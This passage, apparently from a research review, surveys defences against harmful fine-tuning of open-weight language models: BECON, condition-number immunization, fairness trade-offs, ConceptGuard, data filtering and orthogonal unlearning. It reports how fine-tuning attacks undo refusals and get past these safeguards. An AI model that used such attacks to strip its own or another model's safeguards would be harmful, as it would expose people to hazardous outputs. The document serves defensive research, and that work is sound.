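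It is also a fairly easy test. An answer in BeaverTails can belong to several of the 14 categories, and all the answers were collected and labelled in the same way, so a defender who never sees the category "crime" may still see many similar examples. Attacks that used HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions, could break the safeguard. A safeguard built on harmful questions and answers also failed to protect against training on toxic text. These failures matter because a real attacker is unlikely to use the same dataset as the defender.

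BECON did better when the harmful examples came from a new source. Nguyen and colleagues took the harmful tenth of the upload from PureBad-100, and the harmful score was between 2.5% and 3.0% on the three benign tasks, compared with 11% to 16% after ordinary safety training. But they still measured harm with questions from BeaverTails, so the result shows only that the new examples didn't make the model much more harmful in the ways BeaverTails covers. The model may still have learned whatever was specific to PureBad-100. Nguyen and colleagues expect protection to weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the examples used to build the safeguard.

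BECON is also much weaker against attackers who train an open-weight model on only harmful data. The harmful score was 1% after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and about 50% after 50. A single run can be unreliable. In the first run with 20 passes, representation noising had a lower harmful score than BECON, 16% against 27%, but in two more runs it scored 44% and 37% while BECON stayed near 25%.

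### A harder test

The usual test changes the subject, the form of the answer and the harmfulness all at once. A better one would vary them separately. The table crosses harmfulness with the form of the answer:

| | The answer is a label | The answer is advice in full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Judging film reviews | Teaching shop managers how staff steal from tills |
| Harmful | Sorting people's posts by the writer's religion | Telling someone how to steal from a till |

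The usual test mostly compares film reviews with advice on stealing. A safeguard that has learned to recognise the form of the answer would do well on both, but it would block the course for shop managers and allow the tool for finding a religious minority. Testing all four tasks would reveal both errors. The advice on stealing and the course for shop managers are both about tills, so comparing them is a much better check on selectivity than using arithmetic.

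The tester should choose the harmful examples and benign tasks without the defender's help, preferably after the safeguard is finished. The tester should also run some attacks after harmless fine-tuning, since many people will share the model in that state. Finally, the tester should report how often the safeguard allows harmful tasks and how often it blocks benign ones, at several thresholds, so that readers who disagree with the defender about which error rates are tolerable can use a different threshold.

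Some tests of selectivity need no new data. BeaverTails also contains answers that its labellers judged safe, and a tester could use those as a benign fine-tuning task. The tester would first have to remove the refusals, because teaching a model only to refuse doesn't test whether it can still learn anything useful about a sensitive subject.

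## When the harmful and the benign task are too alike to separate

If a safeguard blocks the course for shop managers along with the advice on stealing, its developers may have trained it badly, or the two tasks may have too much in common for any safeguard to separate them. For simple models, whether two tasks can be separated is a mathematical question. The answer depends on whether the tasks share their inputs and how closely their labels are correlated.

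### Slowing down one task and not the other

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse a model with two parts. The first is a feature extractor, here just a matrix $\theta$, which turns an input $x$ into features $x^\top\theta$. The developer releases $\theta$, and a user keeps it fixed and trains a linear classifier $w$ on the features. If the rows of $X_H$ are the attacker's inputs and $Y_H$ holds their labels, the attacker minimises the squared error

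$$\lVert X_H\,\theta\, w - Y_H\rVert^2.$$

Apart from a constant factor, the curvature of this loss is the matrix

$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H,$$

where $K_H$ is the covariance of the inputs. It records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. The benign task has its own covariance $K_B$ and curvature $H_B(\theta)$.

Gradient descent has trouble with a loss that is steeply curved in one direction and nearly flat in another. The steep direction limits the step size, because a larger step would overshoot, and steps that small make little progress in the flat direction. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the two curvatures. With a suitable fixed step size, the classifier $w_t$ after $t$ steps approaches the best one, $w^*$, at least as fast as this:

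$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2.$$

The formula guarantees that the squared distance falls to 1% of its starting value within 17 steps when $\kappa = 4$ and within 72 steps when $\kappa = 16$.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it meets three conditions:

1. The harmful task has a much higher condition number with the released features than with the raw inputs: $\kappa(H_H(\theta)) \gg \kappa(H_H(I))$, where the identity matrix $I$ leaves the inputs unchanged.
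2. The benign task has no higher a condition number than with the raw inputs: $\kappa(H_B(\theta)) \le \kappa(H_B(I))$.
3. The model still performs about as well on the benign task.

In this linear setting, any invertible $\theta$ meets the third condition exactly, because the classifier can compensate for it. The first condition resembles the aim of task blocking, since an attacker would do better to discard the released features and start from the raw inputs.

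The *relative immunization ratio* combines the first two conditions in one number:

$$\text{RIR}(\theta) = \frac{\kappa(H_H(\theta))\,/\,\kappa(H_H(I))}{\kappa(H_B(\theta))\,/\,\kappa(H_B(I))}.$$

It should be far above 1.

### How different the inputs have to be

Suppose there are two inputs. The benign data vary mostly along the second and the harmful data mostly along the first:

$$K_B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_H = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

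With the raw inputs, both tasks have a condition number of 4. Now let the developer release $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which doubles the first input:

$$\theta^\top K_B\,\theta = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^\top K_H\,\theta = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling the first input evens out the benign data, which lowers its condition number from 4 to 1. It also makes the harmful data more lopsided, which raises its condition number from 4 to 16. The ratio of the harmful change to the benign change is therefore $(16/4)/(1/4) = 16$.

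If the covariances are equal, this is impossible. The two curvature matrices are then identical for every $\theta$, so the ratio of their condition numbers is always 1. The first two conditions contradict each other, because they require the same number both to rise a lot and not to rise at all. The same holds if one covariance is a multiple of the other, since multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its condition number.

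Between these cases, one can work out from the definition how much separation is possible. For each direction $v$ in the space of inputs, divide the variation of the harmful data, $v^\top K_H v$, by that of the benign data, $v^\top K_B v$. Let $\rho$ be the largest of these quotients divided by the smallest. Then, for every invertible $\theta$,

$$\kappa(H_H(\theta)) \le \rho\;\kappa(H_B(\theta)).$$

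In the example, the quotients range from $1/4$ to 4, so $\rho = 16$, and $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ achieves the best possible result. If $\rho$ were 1.2, the harmful condition number could be at most 1.2 times the benign one, however the defender trained the features. A defender can calculate $\rho$ from the two sets of inputs before training.

The tasks are inseparable only if the singular vectors of the two covariances, which are the directions of greatest variation, second-greatest and so on, match and the amounts of variation along them also match, up to a constant factor. Zheng and colleagues write that no $\theta$ can work if the singular vectors match perfectly, which is too strong. For example, $K_B = \mathrm{diag}(16,1)$ and $K_H = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ have the same singular vectors, but $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(1/4,1)$ lowers the benign condition number from 16 to 1 and raises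 the harmful one from 2 to 8.

### Two questions about the same biographies

The labels $Y_H$ affect the loss but not its curvature, because they drop out of the second derivative. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm therefore takes the harmful inputs but not the harmful labels.

Their definition implies that two tasks on the same inputs can't be separated in this setting, although they don't state this as a theorem. The tasks in the biography experiment, gender identification and profession classification, use the same texts, so they have the same covariance and the ratio is 1 for every $\theta$. A non-linear feature extractor wouldn't change this by itself. For deep networks, Zheng and colleagues calculate the curvature from the network's features instead of the raw inputs, but the same biographies still produce the same features for both tasks.

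In effect, this method defines "harmful" as a kind of input, much as SOPHON's uniform loss does. A developer who immunized a model against a set of faces would slow the training of every linear classifier on those faces.

Yet Henderson and colleagues did separate gender from profession. Unlike the linear analysis, their method used the gender labels, their attackers could retrain the whole non-linear network, and their test measured accuracy instead of curvature. They describe their aim as finding parameters from which training on the harmful task tends to get stuck in a poor local optimum, while good parameters for the desired task remain easy to reach. The linear setting has no poor local optima, because the squared error is shaped like a single bowl.

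Even in the linear setting, labels can help separate the tasks if we measure training progress instead of the condition number. Suppose two inputs vary equally and independently, and profession depends only on the first and gender only on the second. With $\theta = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, the curvature is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.0001)$ for both tasks, so both have a condition number of 10,000 and the ratio is 1. But a user who starts from zero weights, with a step size of 1 to suit the steep direction, learns to predict profession in one step. An attacker with the same starting weights and step size covers only 0.01% of the remaining distance per step, and needs almost 7,000 steps to get halfway to a gender classifier.

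This $\theta$ is selective in practice, at least against an attacker who keeps to that step size. But it fails the second condition for an immunized model, because it raises the benign condition number from 1 to 10,000. The condition number describes the worst case over all possible labels, but profession happens to depend only on the steep direction. A defender needs the labels to find such a $\theta$, and the condition number doesn't depend on them.

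### Houses, digits and photographs

Zheng and colleagues train $\theta$ with an objective that has three terms. The first raises the harmful condition number, the second lowers the benign condition number, and the third is the ordinary loss on the benign task. They prove that each of the first two terms moves its condition number in the right direction when applied alone with a small enough step. The proof doesn't cover all three terms together, so the balance between them has to be tuned.

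The first test used records of house sales, with 79 inputs per house, and divided the houses by zoning category. One part was used for a benign task, predicting plot size, and the other for a "harmful" one, predicting sale price. The table shows the factor by which each method changed the two condition numbers. IMMA is an earlier safeguard that simulates an attack.

| Method | Harmful condition number | Benign condition number | Ratio |
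|---|---|---|---|
| Only raising the harmful condition number | × 90.0 | × 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | × 7.1 | × 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Minimising the difference of the two directly | × 1.5 | × 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Full method | × 18.9 | × 0.053 | 356.2 |

The first row slows harmful training the most, but it slows benign training almost as much, which a test on the harmful task alone would miss. The third row shows a weakness of the ratio. The benign condition number fell so far that the ratio is 92.6, even though the harmful one rose by only half. The full method is clearly better than both. Still, these results test the theory more than they show protection, since a computer can solve a least-squares problem with 79 inputs exactly in a fraction of a second, without gradient descent.

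The second test used the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each digit defined one yes-or-no task, and the researchers tried all 90 ordered pairs of a harmful and a benign digit. The full method succeeded on every pair, with an average ratio of 70. IMMA succeeded on one pair, and minimising the difference directly failed on 32. The two tasks in a pair can't have used the same images, because identical inputs would have given a ratio of 1, so the method again separated two sets of inputs rather than two questions about the same set.

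With images, a high ratio can also come from unimportant differences. The condition number depends only on the largest and smallest curvature, so a few pixels that vary in one set and hardly at all in the other can raise it greatly. If the harmful label doesn't depend on those pixels, slow training along them barely reduces the attacker's accuracy.

For the third test, the researchers immunized two networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by retraining only their last layers. ImageNet was the benign task. The harmful task was either Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, or Country211, in which the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. The factors compare each network with its own state before immunization. All figures are averages over three runs, so the ratio need not equal one factor divided by the other.

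| Network | Harmful task | Harmful condition number | Benign condition number | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT | Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT | Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

The ratios are much lower than for house prices, especially for ResNet18, which also lost 5.9 points of accuracy in one case and 3.2 in the other. The third condition holds automatically in the linear setting but is not guaranteed here. Zheng and colleagues conclude that one can immunize a non-linear model without making it less effective at the other task. That conclusion fits ViT, whose accuracy rose slightly, better than ResNet18. But immunization may not be the main cause of ResNet18's loss of accuracy. IMMA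 failed to immunize it against Cars, with a ratio of 0.97, and accuracy still fell to 63.57%.

When the researchers trained linear classifiers on Cars, the networks from the full method learned more slowly than those from the other methods. This supports the link between curvature and learning speed outside the linear case, for attackers who train only the last layer. Each harmful task in this test again had its own photographs.

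### Why a high condition number is not enough

The convergence formula gives an upper bound on the remaining distance, so it describes the slowest that training can be. An attacker's training may converge much faster. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call a high condition number "necessary but not sufficient" for slow convergence. The speed also depends on the size of the gradient, which measures how steep the loss is at the current parameters.

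The harmful task from the two-input example shows the difference. Its curvature is $\mathrm{diag}(16,1)$, so the loss can be written as $\tfrac12(16a^2 + b^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the classifier's errors in the steep and the flat direction. Consider two starting points with the same loss of 8 and a step size of $1/16$:

| Start | Size of the gradient | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | 16 | 0 |
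| $a=0,\ b=4$ | 4 | 7.03 |

The condition number is 16 in both cases. The first attacker finishes in one step and the second has barely begun.

Nguyen and colleagues generalise this by deriving a lower bound on how far the harmful loss remains above its minimum after a given number of steps. The bound is higher when the condition number is high and the gradients along the way are small. Their safeguard, BECON, therefore also tries to put the released model on a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat. During training, BECON takes a short step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the model if the loss falls.

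A small gradient might seem to be bad news, because gradients also vanish when a model has finished learning a task. Nguyen and colleagues answer with a pair of inequalities:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\max}} \;\le\; L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $L$ is the harmful loss, $L^*$ its minimum, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ the largest and smallest curvature. A small gradient proves that the model is near the minimum only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is not too small. In the example, the second attacker has a gradient of 4 and is 8 above the minimum. If the curvature in the flat direction were 0.01 instead of 1, a gradient of just 0.4 would be compatible with the same gap. BECON pushes $\sigma_{\min}$ down on purpose, and training on refusals keeps the plateau at a point where the model behaves safely.

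The evidence that both parts matter is mixed. On Llama-2-7B with a customer upload of arithmetic problems and harmful examples, adding only the condition-number term to ordinary safety training lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 20.1%. Adding only the plateau term lowered it to 10.4%, and adding both lowered it to 3.7%. This fits the theory well, but when the upload contained news articles instead of arithmetic, the condition-number term alone lowered the score from 34.6% to 13.6%, and adding the plateau term didn't lower it further. The two terms are also hard to tell apart, because BECON's condition-number term changes the size of gradients too. Calculating the true curvature of a language model is impractical, so BECON estimates the smallest and largest curvature from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples.

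Nguyen and colleagues also adapted Zheng and colleagues' older method to Llama-2-7B, where it gave no protection. The harmful scores on three kinds of upload were 38.6%, 38.0% and 27.8%, compared with 36.3%, 34.6% and 23.9% for ordinary safety training. Zheng and colleagues might have adapted the method better, but they designed it for linear classifiers, so there was little reason to expect it to work on a language model.

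The newer theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on the full dataset, and neither assumption holds when people fine-tune language models. Its lower bound also shrinks as the attacker takes more or larger steps, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, from February 2026, proves that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training against a broad class of methods that slow convergence, with an overhead that grows only linearly with model size.

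Unlike the curvature, the gradient depends on the labels, which is the important difference for selectivity. In the linear setting, the gradient is proportional to $\theta^\top X^\top(X\theta w - Y)$, so two tasks on the same inputs can have different gradients even though their curvature is identical. A plateau could therefore slow gender identification without affecting profession classification, if the two gradients are different enough.

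In language models, harmful and useful training appear to overlap heavily. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions in which different kinds of fine-tuning move a model's weights. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with useful fine-tuning, more than with the safety training it might be expected to reverse. This suggests that harmful and useful fine-tuning both rely on a general set of directions for learning, so flattening the loss along those directions would slow both. However, this evidence comes from models without a special safeguard, and a defender might be able to train a model so that the two overlap less.

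### When the permitted answer gives away the forbidden one

Labels help a defender only to the extent that the two tasks have different answers. Suppose that a model distinguishes nurses from surgeons perfectly and that half of the biographies belong to each profession. To use invented figures, let 90% of the nurses be women and 85% of the surgeons be men. Somebody who guesses "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is then right about gender in

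$$\frac{0.90 + 0.85}{2} = 87.5\%$$

of cases. Without the classifier, the best strategy is to guess "woman" every time, which is right in 52.5% of cases.

The attacker can do this without fine-tuning, so no safeguard that keeps the profession classifier perfect can reduce gender identification below 87.5%.

Making the classifier slightly less accurate does little to stop the attacker. If it errs on a random 10% of biographies, its output still reveals gender with 80% accuracy. It would have to be wrong about 47% of the time before its output was useless to the attacker, and it would then be little better than a coin toss.

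Random errors are not the only option, since a defender could choose the errors to hide gender as efficiently as possible. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that applies to this strategy too. Their subject is fairness, and they start from *demographic parity*, which in this example means that the classifier answers "nurse" equally often for women and men. Under demographic parity, the answer carries no information about gender, which is what a defender who wants to hide gender needs. The theorem is that the error rates for the two groups then satisfy

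$$\text{Err}_{\text{women}} + \text{Err}_{\text{men}} \;\ge\; \big|P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{woman}) - P(\text{nurse}\mid\text{man})\big|.$$

Within each group, the share of people the classifier labels as nurses can differ from the true share by at most the error rate for that group. Parity makes the two predicted shares equal, so the two error rates must add up to at least the gap between the true shares.

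In the example, 85.7% of the women and 10.5% of the men are nurses, a gap of 75.2 percentage points. A classifier that hides gender completely must therefore be wrong about at least 37.6% of one group. Its overall accuracy can't exceed 64%, even if it is given everyone's true gender and profession.

Zhao and Gordon also cover partial hiding. If the classifier answers "nurse" more often for women than for men by a margin $\Delta$, its error rates for women and for men must add up to at least the true gap minus $\Delta$. The table applies this to the nurses and surgeons. Each accuracy or error in it is the average of the figure for women and the figure for men.

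| Margin $\Delta$ | Accuracy of guessing gender from the answer | Lowest possible error on profession |
|---|---|---|
| 75.2 points | 87.6% | 0% |
| 50 points | 75.0% | 12.6% |
| 25 points | 62.5% | 25.1% |
| 0 points | 50.0% | 37.6% |

Each percentage point taken from the attacker costs at least one percentage point of accuracy at the benign task.

The theorem needs few assumptions. The label and the protected attribute each take two values, although Zhao and Gordon say their main results extend to attributes with more. Inputs, labels and attributes have a fixed joint distribution, and the error rates count the two groups equally regardless of size. The features, the classifier and the training method can be anything, so a better algorithm or a bigger model cannot get around the limit. The same reasoning applies to a feature extractor whose features carry no information about gender, because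 any classifier trained on them will satisfy demographic parity.

But the limit matters only when the labels are correlated. If women and men were equally likely to be nurses, the right-hand side would be zero and the theorem would impose no limit. Where the correlation is weak, hiding the attribute can add little error. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. The ordinary network predicted a high income more often for men than for women, with a gap of 18.9 percentage points, and its overall error was 15.7%. Adversarial training of the kind used in censoring cut the gap to 3.2 points and raised the error only to 16.6%. Stronger adversarial training cut the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the error to 20.1%.

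Fairness researchers have other goals that avoid the trade-off, but they don't help here. One is *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates for both groups. It is a reasonable goal for somebody who wants a classifier to serve women and men equally well, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that it doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. But the perfect classifier of nurses and surgeons, which satisfies accuracy parity because it makes no errors in either group, still reveals gender in 87.5% of cases.

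This is consistent with the result of Henderson and colleagues. Many of the 28 occupations in their data were presumably less lopsided than nursing and surgery in the example, and their profession classifier was imperfect. They also aimed only to reduce attackers' performance to that of a random network, not to remove all information about gender.

If the permitted answers reveal too much, a defender can still change the benign task, for example by using broader labels. A classifier that labels both nurses and surgeons as "medical staff" doesn't reveal which of them are likely to be women, but it is also useless to a hospital that wants to hire a surgeon.

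## Hazardous knowledge that also has legitimate uses

A classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, so its developer can check what each one reveals. Users of a general-purpose language model describe the task in the prompt, and the answer can be any text, so a developer who wants to block harmful tasks can't list them all. The developer usually defines them instead by subject, such as dangerous biology, or by a collection of requests that somebody has labelled harmful.

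Subjects can't be neatly sorted into harmful and beneficial either. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps researchers design vaccines, but could also help someone make the virus more infectious. People who defend computer networks study the same weaknesses as people who break into them. In these subjects, the same paragraph can be both the permitted answer and the forbidden one, whereas in the example of the nurses and surgeons, the permitted answer only gave clues to the forbidden one.

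### Three meanings of "harmful"

In most of the tests described so far, a model counts as harmful if it complies with harmful requests. Testers ask it questions from a set like BeaverTails and count the bad answers. BECON and the coupling safeguards aim to keep this count low after fine-tuning. Representation noising tries to remove information, but it was evaluated mainly on the model's answers, so in practice it has the same aim. Compliance is a behaviour, and complying with some harmful requests, such as a request to write an insult, takes no special knowledge.

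A model can also be considered harmful if it holds hazardous knowledge, whether or not it would share that knowledge. Researchers usually measure this with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover knowledge close to what somebody would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, but are meant to be harmless themselves. The adaptation of MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct targeted this kind of harm, as do most attempts to make models unlearn dangerous science.

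The last sense concerns how a model applies a concept. A model that understands phishing can write a training course for bank staff or a phishing email that targets them. A safeguard against harmful application would have to preserve that understanding and block only its harmful uses. This sense is closest to what people object to, but a safeguard based on it is the hardest to build into weights that a stranger can retrain.

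A safeguard that appears to remove hazardous knowledge may still not stop a model from complying with hazardous requests. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text while trying to preserve those on benign text. On hazardous biology questions posed without answer options, RMU lowered Qwen2.5-14B's share of correct answers from 42.7% to 8.4%. But the model refused only 0.4% of the questions and answered most of the rest incorrectly. Incorrect answers can still be dangerous, and at least one of three AI judges found usable details, such as quantities or procedures, in 13.8% of the responses.

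### Pairing harmful and benign uses

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a test from 2,583 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals users' data, and the benign one is for ways to protect users' data on a network. The pairs cover 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103).

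GPT-5 drew most of the boundary between harmful and benign examples, and two master's students checked samples of its work. The harmful half of the dataset comes from a public collection of harmful prompts with answers by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 tagged each prompt with the general concept behind it, leaving out concepts it judged malicious in themselves. The students checked whether the concepts had both harmful and legitimate uses in about 1,000 of the 6,732 tagged examples. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81. They then merged narrow concepts into broader ones and discarded examples they couldn't agree on, which left 2,583. For each of these, GPT-5 wrote a benign question on the same concept and an answer of similar length and style. The students checked 15% of the benign examples, with a kappa of 0.88, and GPT-5 redid the ones that failed.

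This is much closer to a fair test of selectivity than comparing film reviews with advice on stealing, because the subject and form of the answer are roughly the same within each pair. It still allows some shortcuts. Kale and Harris point out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model might separate the two halves by style. The benign questions also lean towards defence and education. For example, the benign partner of a request to write fake news asks how to recognise it. A model may find it easier to tell attack from defence than to tell a harmful active use of a skill from a legitimate one.

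Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves, so that it learned the harmful answers ($D_H$) and the benign ones ($D_B$). They then applied an unlearning method to remove only $D_H$. To measure memorisation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer and compared its continuation with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked it questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the responses to harmful questions for harmfulness and the responses to benign questions for helpfulness. For a model $f$ and a concept $c$, the separation score is

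$$\text{Sep}(f,c) = \text{Help}_c(f) - \text{Harm}_c(f).$$

Overall contextual separation is the average of this score over concepts, weighted by the number of questions about each. A model that is always helpful with benign questions and never harmful with the others scores 1.

They tested four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the harmful answers while ordinary training continues on the benign ones. SimNPO makes the harmful answers less likely using a loss adapted from preference training. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after making the harmful words in them less likely, and RMU changes the model's internal activations. The table gives the separation scores for three sizes of Qwen-2.5 and for Llama-3.1-8B, along with two comparison models that the researchers trained without unlearning.

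| | Qwen, 3B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 32B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| After learning both halves | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.34 | | | 0.43 |
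| Trained on benign answers only | 0.56 | | | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent caused the greatest loss of benign knowledge. On Qwen-2.5-3B, it cut memorisation of harmful answers from 0.63 to 0.11, but also cut retention of benign answers from 0.67 to 0.18. When the researchers asked benign questions directly, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.70 to 0.09, below the 0.18 scored by the original model, which had never seen those answers. SimNPO preserved more benign answers on the same model, with benign retention at 0.46 and harmful memorisation at 0.16.

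The separation score weighs the two errors equally, so a model can score higher than another despite being more harmful. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the RMU model's score of 0.26 is slightly above the 0.22 of the original model, before any training. But the RMU model's harmfulness score was twice as high, at 0.22 compared with 0.11. Its separation score was still higher because its helpfulness score was 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the original.

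The model trained only on benign answers shows what perfect unlearning would achieve, and the best unlearning method on Llama scored half as high (0.31 against 0.62). Adding refusals to the benign training also beat every unlearning method, though Kale and Harris caution that this comparison favours the refusals. The questions resembled the training data, and nobody tested whether the model had lost any ability to do harm. That test matters a lot for an open-weight model, because training on a few harmful examples can undo refusals.

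Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Qwen-2.5-3B, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. On Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best for every method. Automation was in the top three for three methods on Qwen but in the bottom three for all four on Llama, which is good evidence that how well a concept separates depends partly on the model. But the conclusion holds only for which concepts separate well, because the method can greatly affect how well they separate overall. On Qwen-2.5-32B, overall separation was 0.01 with one of gradient ascent and RMU, and 0.53 with the other.

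ConceptGuard doesn't test whether fine-tuning can restore the harmful uses. It also leaves out subjects such as bioterrorism, because GPT-5 had instructions to skip any concept for which merely seeking information could be risky. For those subjects, other researchers have tried to keep the knowledge out of the model.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering the data should prevent a model from learning this hazardous knowledge in the first place, so that a safeguard applied after pretraining doesn't have to remove or suppress it.

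O'Brien and colleagues needed a definition of "hazardous" that a computer could apply to hundreds of millions of documents with little compute. They started with 24,453 research papers that WMDP's creators had collected in connection with its biology questions. They had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if the hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

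The strong filter discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in a final training stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier that could exempt them from removal, and it removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

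WMDP's experts chose the subject and the papers, Llama extracted words from the papers, and O'Brien and colleagues set the thresholds. When O'Brien and colleagues had a choice, they erred on the side of removing too much. They also used Llama to label web pages for training the classifier, and instructed it to count borderline texts as hazardous and to lean toward doing the same for technical writing about COVID. They write that they "do not confront" the challenge of deciding where the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge should be.

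The blocklist contains terms like "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are common in ordinary medicine. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test on labelled papers and web pages, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the weak filter removed a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, a study of liver failure in hepatitis B patients and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. It also removed an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

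The filters reduced hazardous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, accuracy fell from 43.0% without filtering to 35.4% with the strong filter and 34.0% with the weak one. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4% with the strong filter and 26.8% with the weak one, about what guessing would give. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one.

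A small loss on MMLU doesn't show how much benign biology knowledge the models lost. O'Brien and colleagues also tested benign biology separately, using school and college questions, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That is reasonable for measuring clearly benign knowledge, but it excludes the subjects in which the filter was most likely to do damage.

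### Protecting the benign directions

Filtering is possible only before pretraining. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tries to separate benign from hazardous uses in a finished model. The method finds the directions that the model's activations take on benign questions and restricts weight changes to the remaining directions.

Let the columns of $V$ be the main directions of the benign activations, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The matrix

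$$P = I - VV^\top$$

removes from any activation $h$ the part that lies along them. If $\Delta W$ is the change that unlearning would make to a layer's weights, the method applies $\Delta W P$ instead. For an activation $h$ that lies entirely within the benign directions, $Ph = 0$, so the change has no effect on it.

Suppose there are two directions and benign activations lie along the first. Removing that direction from a hazardous activation of $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves $(0, 0.6)$, so unlearning can act only on the second component. If the hazardous activation were $(1, 0)$, unlearning couldn't act on it at all, much as the linear theory of overlapping tasks would suggest. In practice, benign activations seem to leave plenty of directions free for unlearning. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, 95% of the variation in benign activations lay in only 8% of the directions on average.

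The benign side of the boundary consists of 2,076 ConceptGuard questions written by GPT-5. The hazardous side is 800 passages on cyberattacks from the WMDP collection, so the two sides were not paired during training. Ronchetti also chose how much of the benign variation to protect, and says "boundary" describes how the prompts were constructed, not a distance measured inside the model.

The main version of the method trains a small add-on to raise the loss on the hazardous passages, subject to the constraint above. With 95% of the benign variation protected, it had these effects on four models:

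| Model | Separation | Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Separation here is the share of benign questions the model agrees to answer minus the share of harmful ones, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Kale and Harris. On Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every benign question. But it lost almost none of its hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to give. The results on SmolLM3-3B support this, since that model hardly ever refused anything before or after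 the method was applied.

Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points of general knowledge. Its benign score was still 99.8%, because that score counts every benign question the model doesn't refuse, regardless of the quality of the answer.

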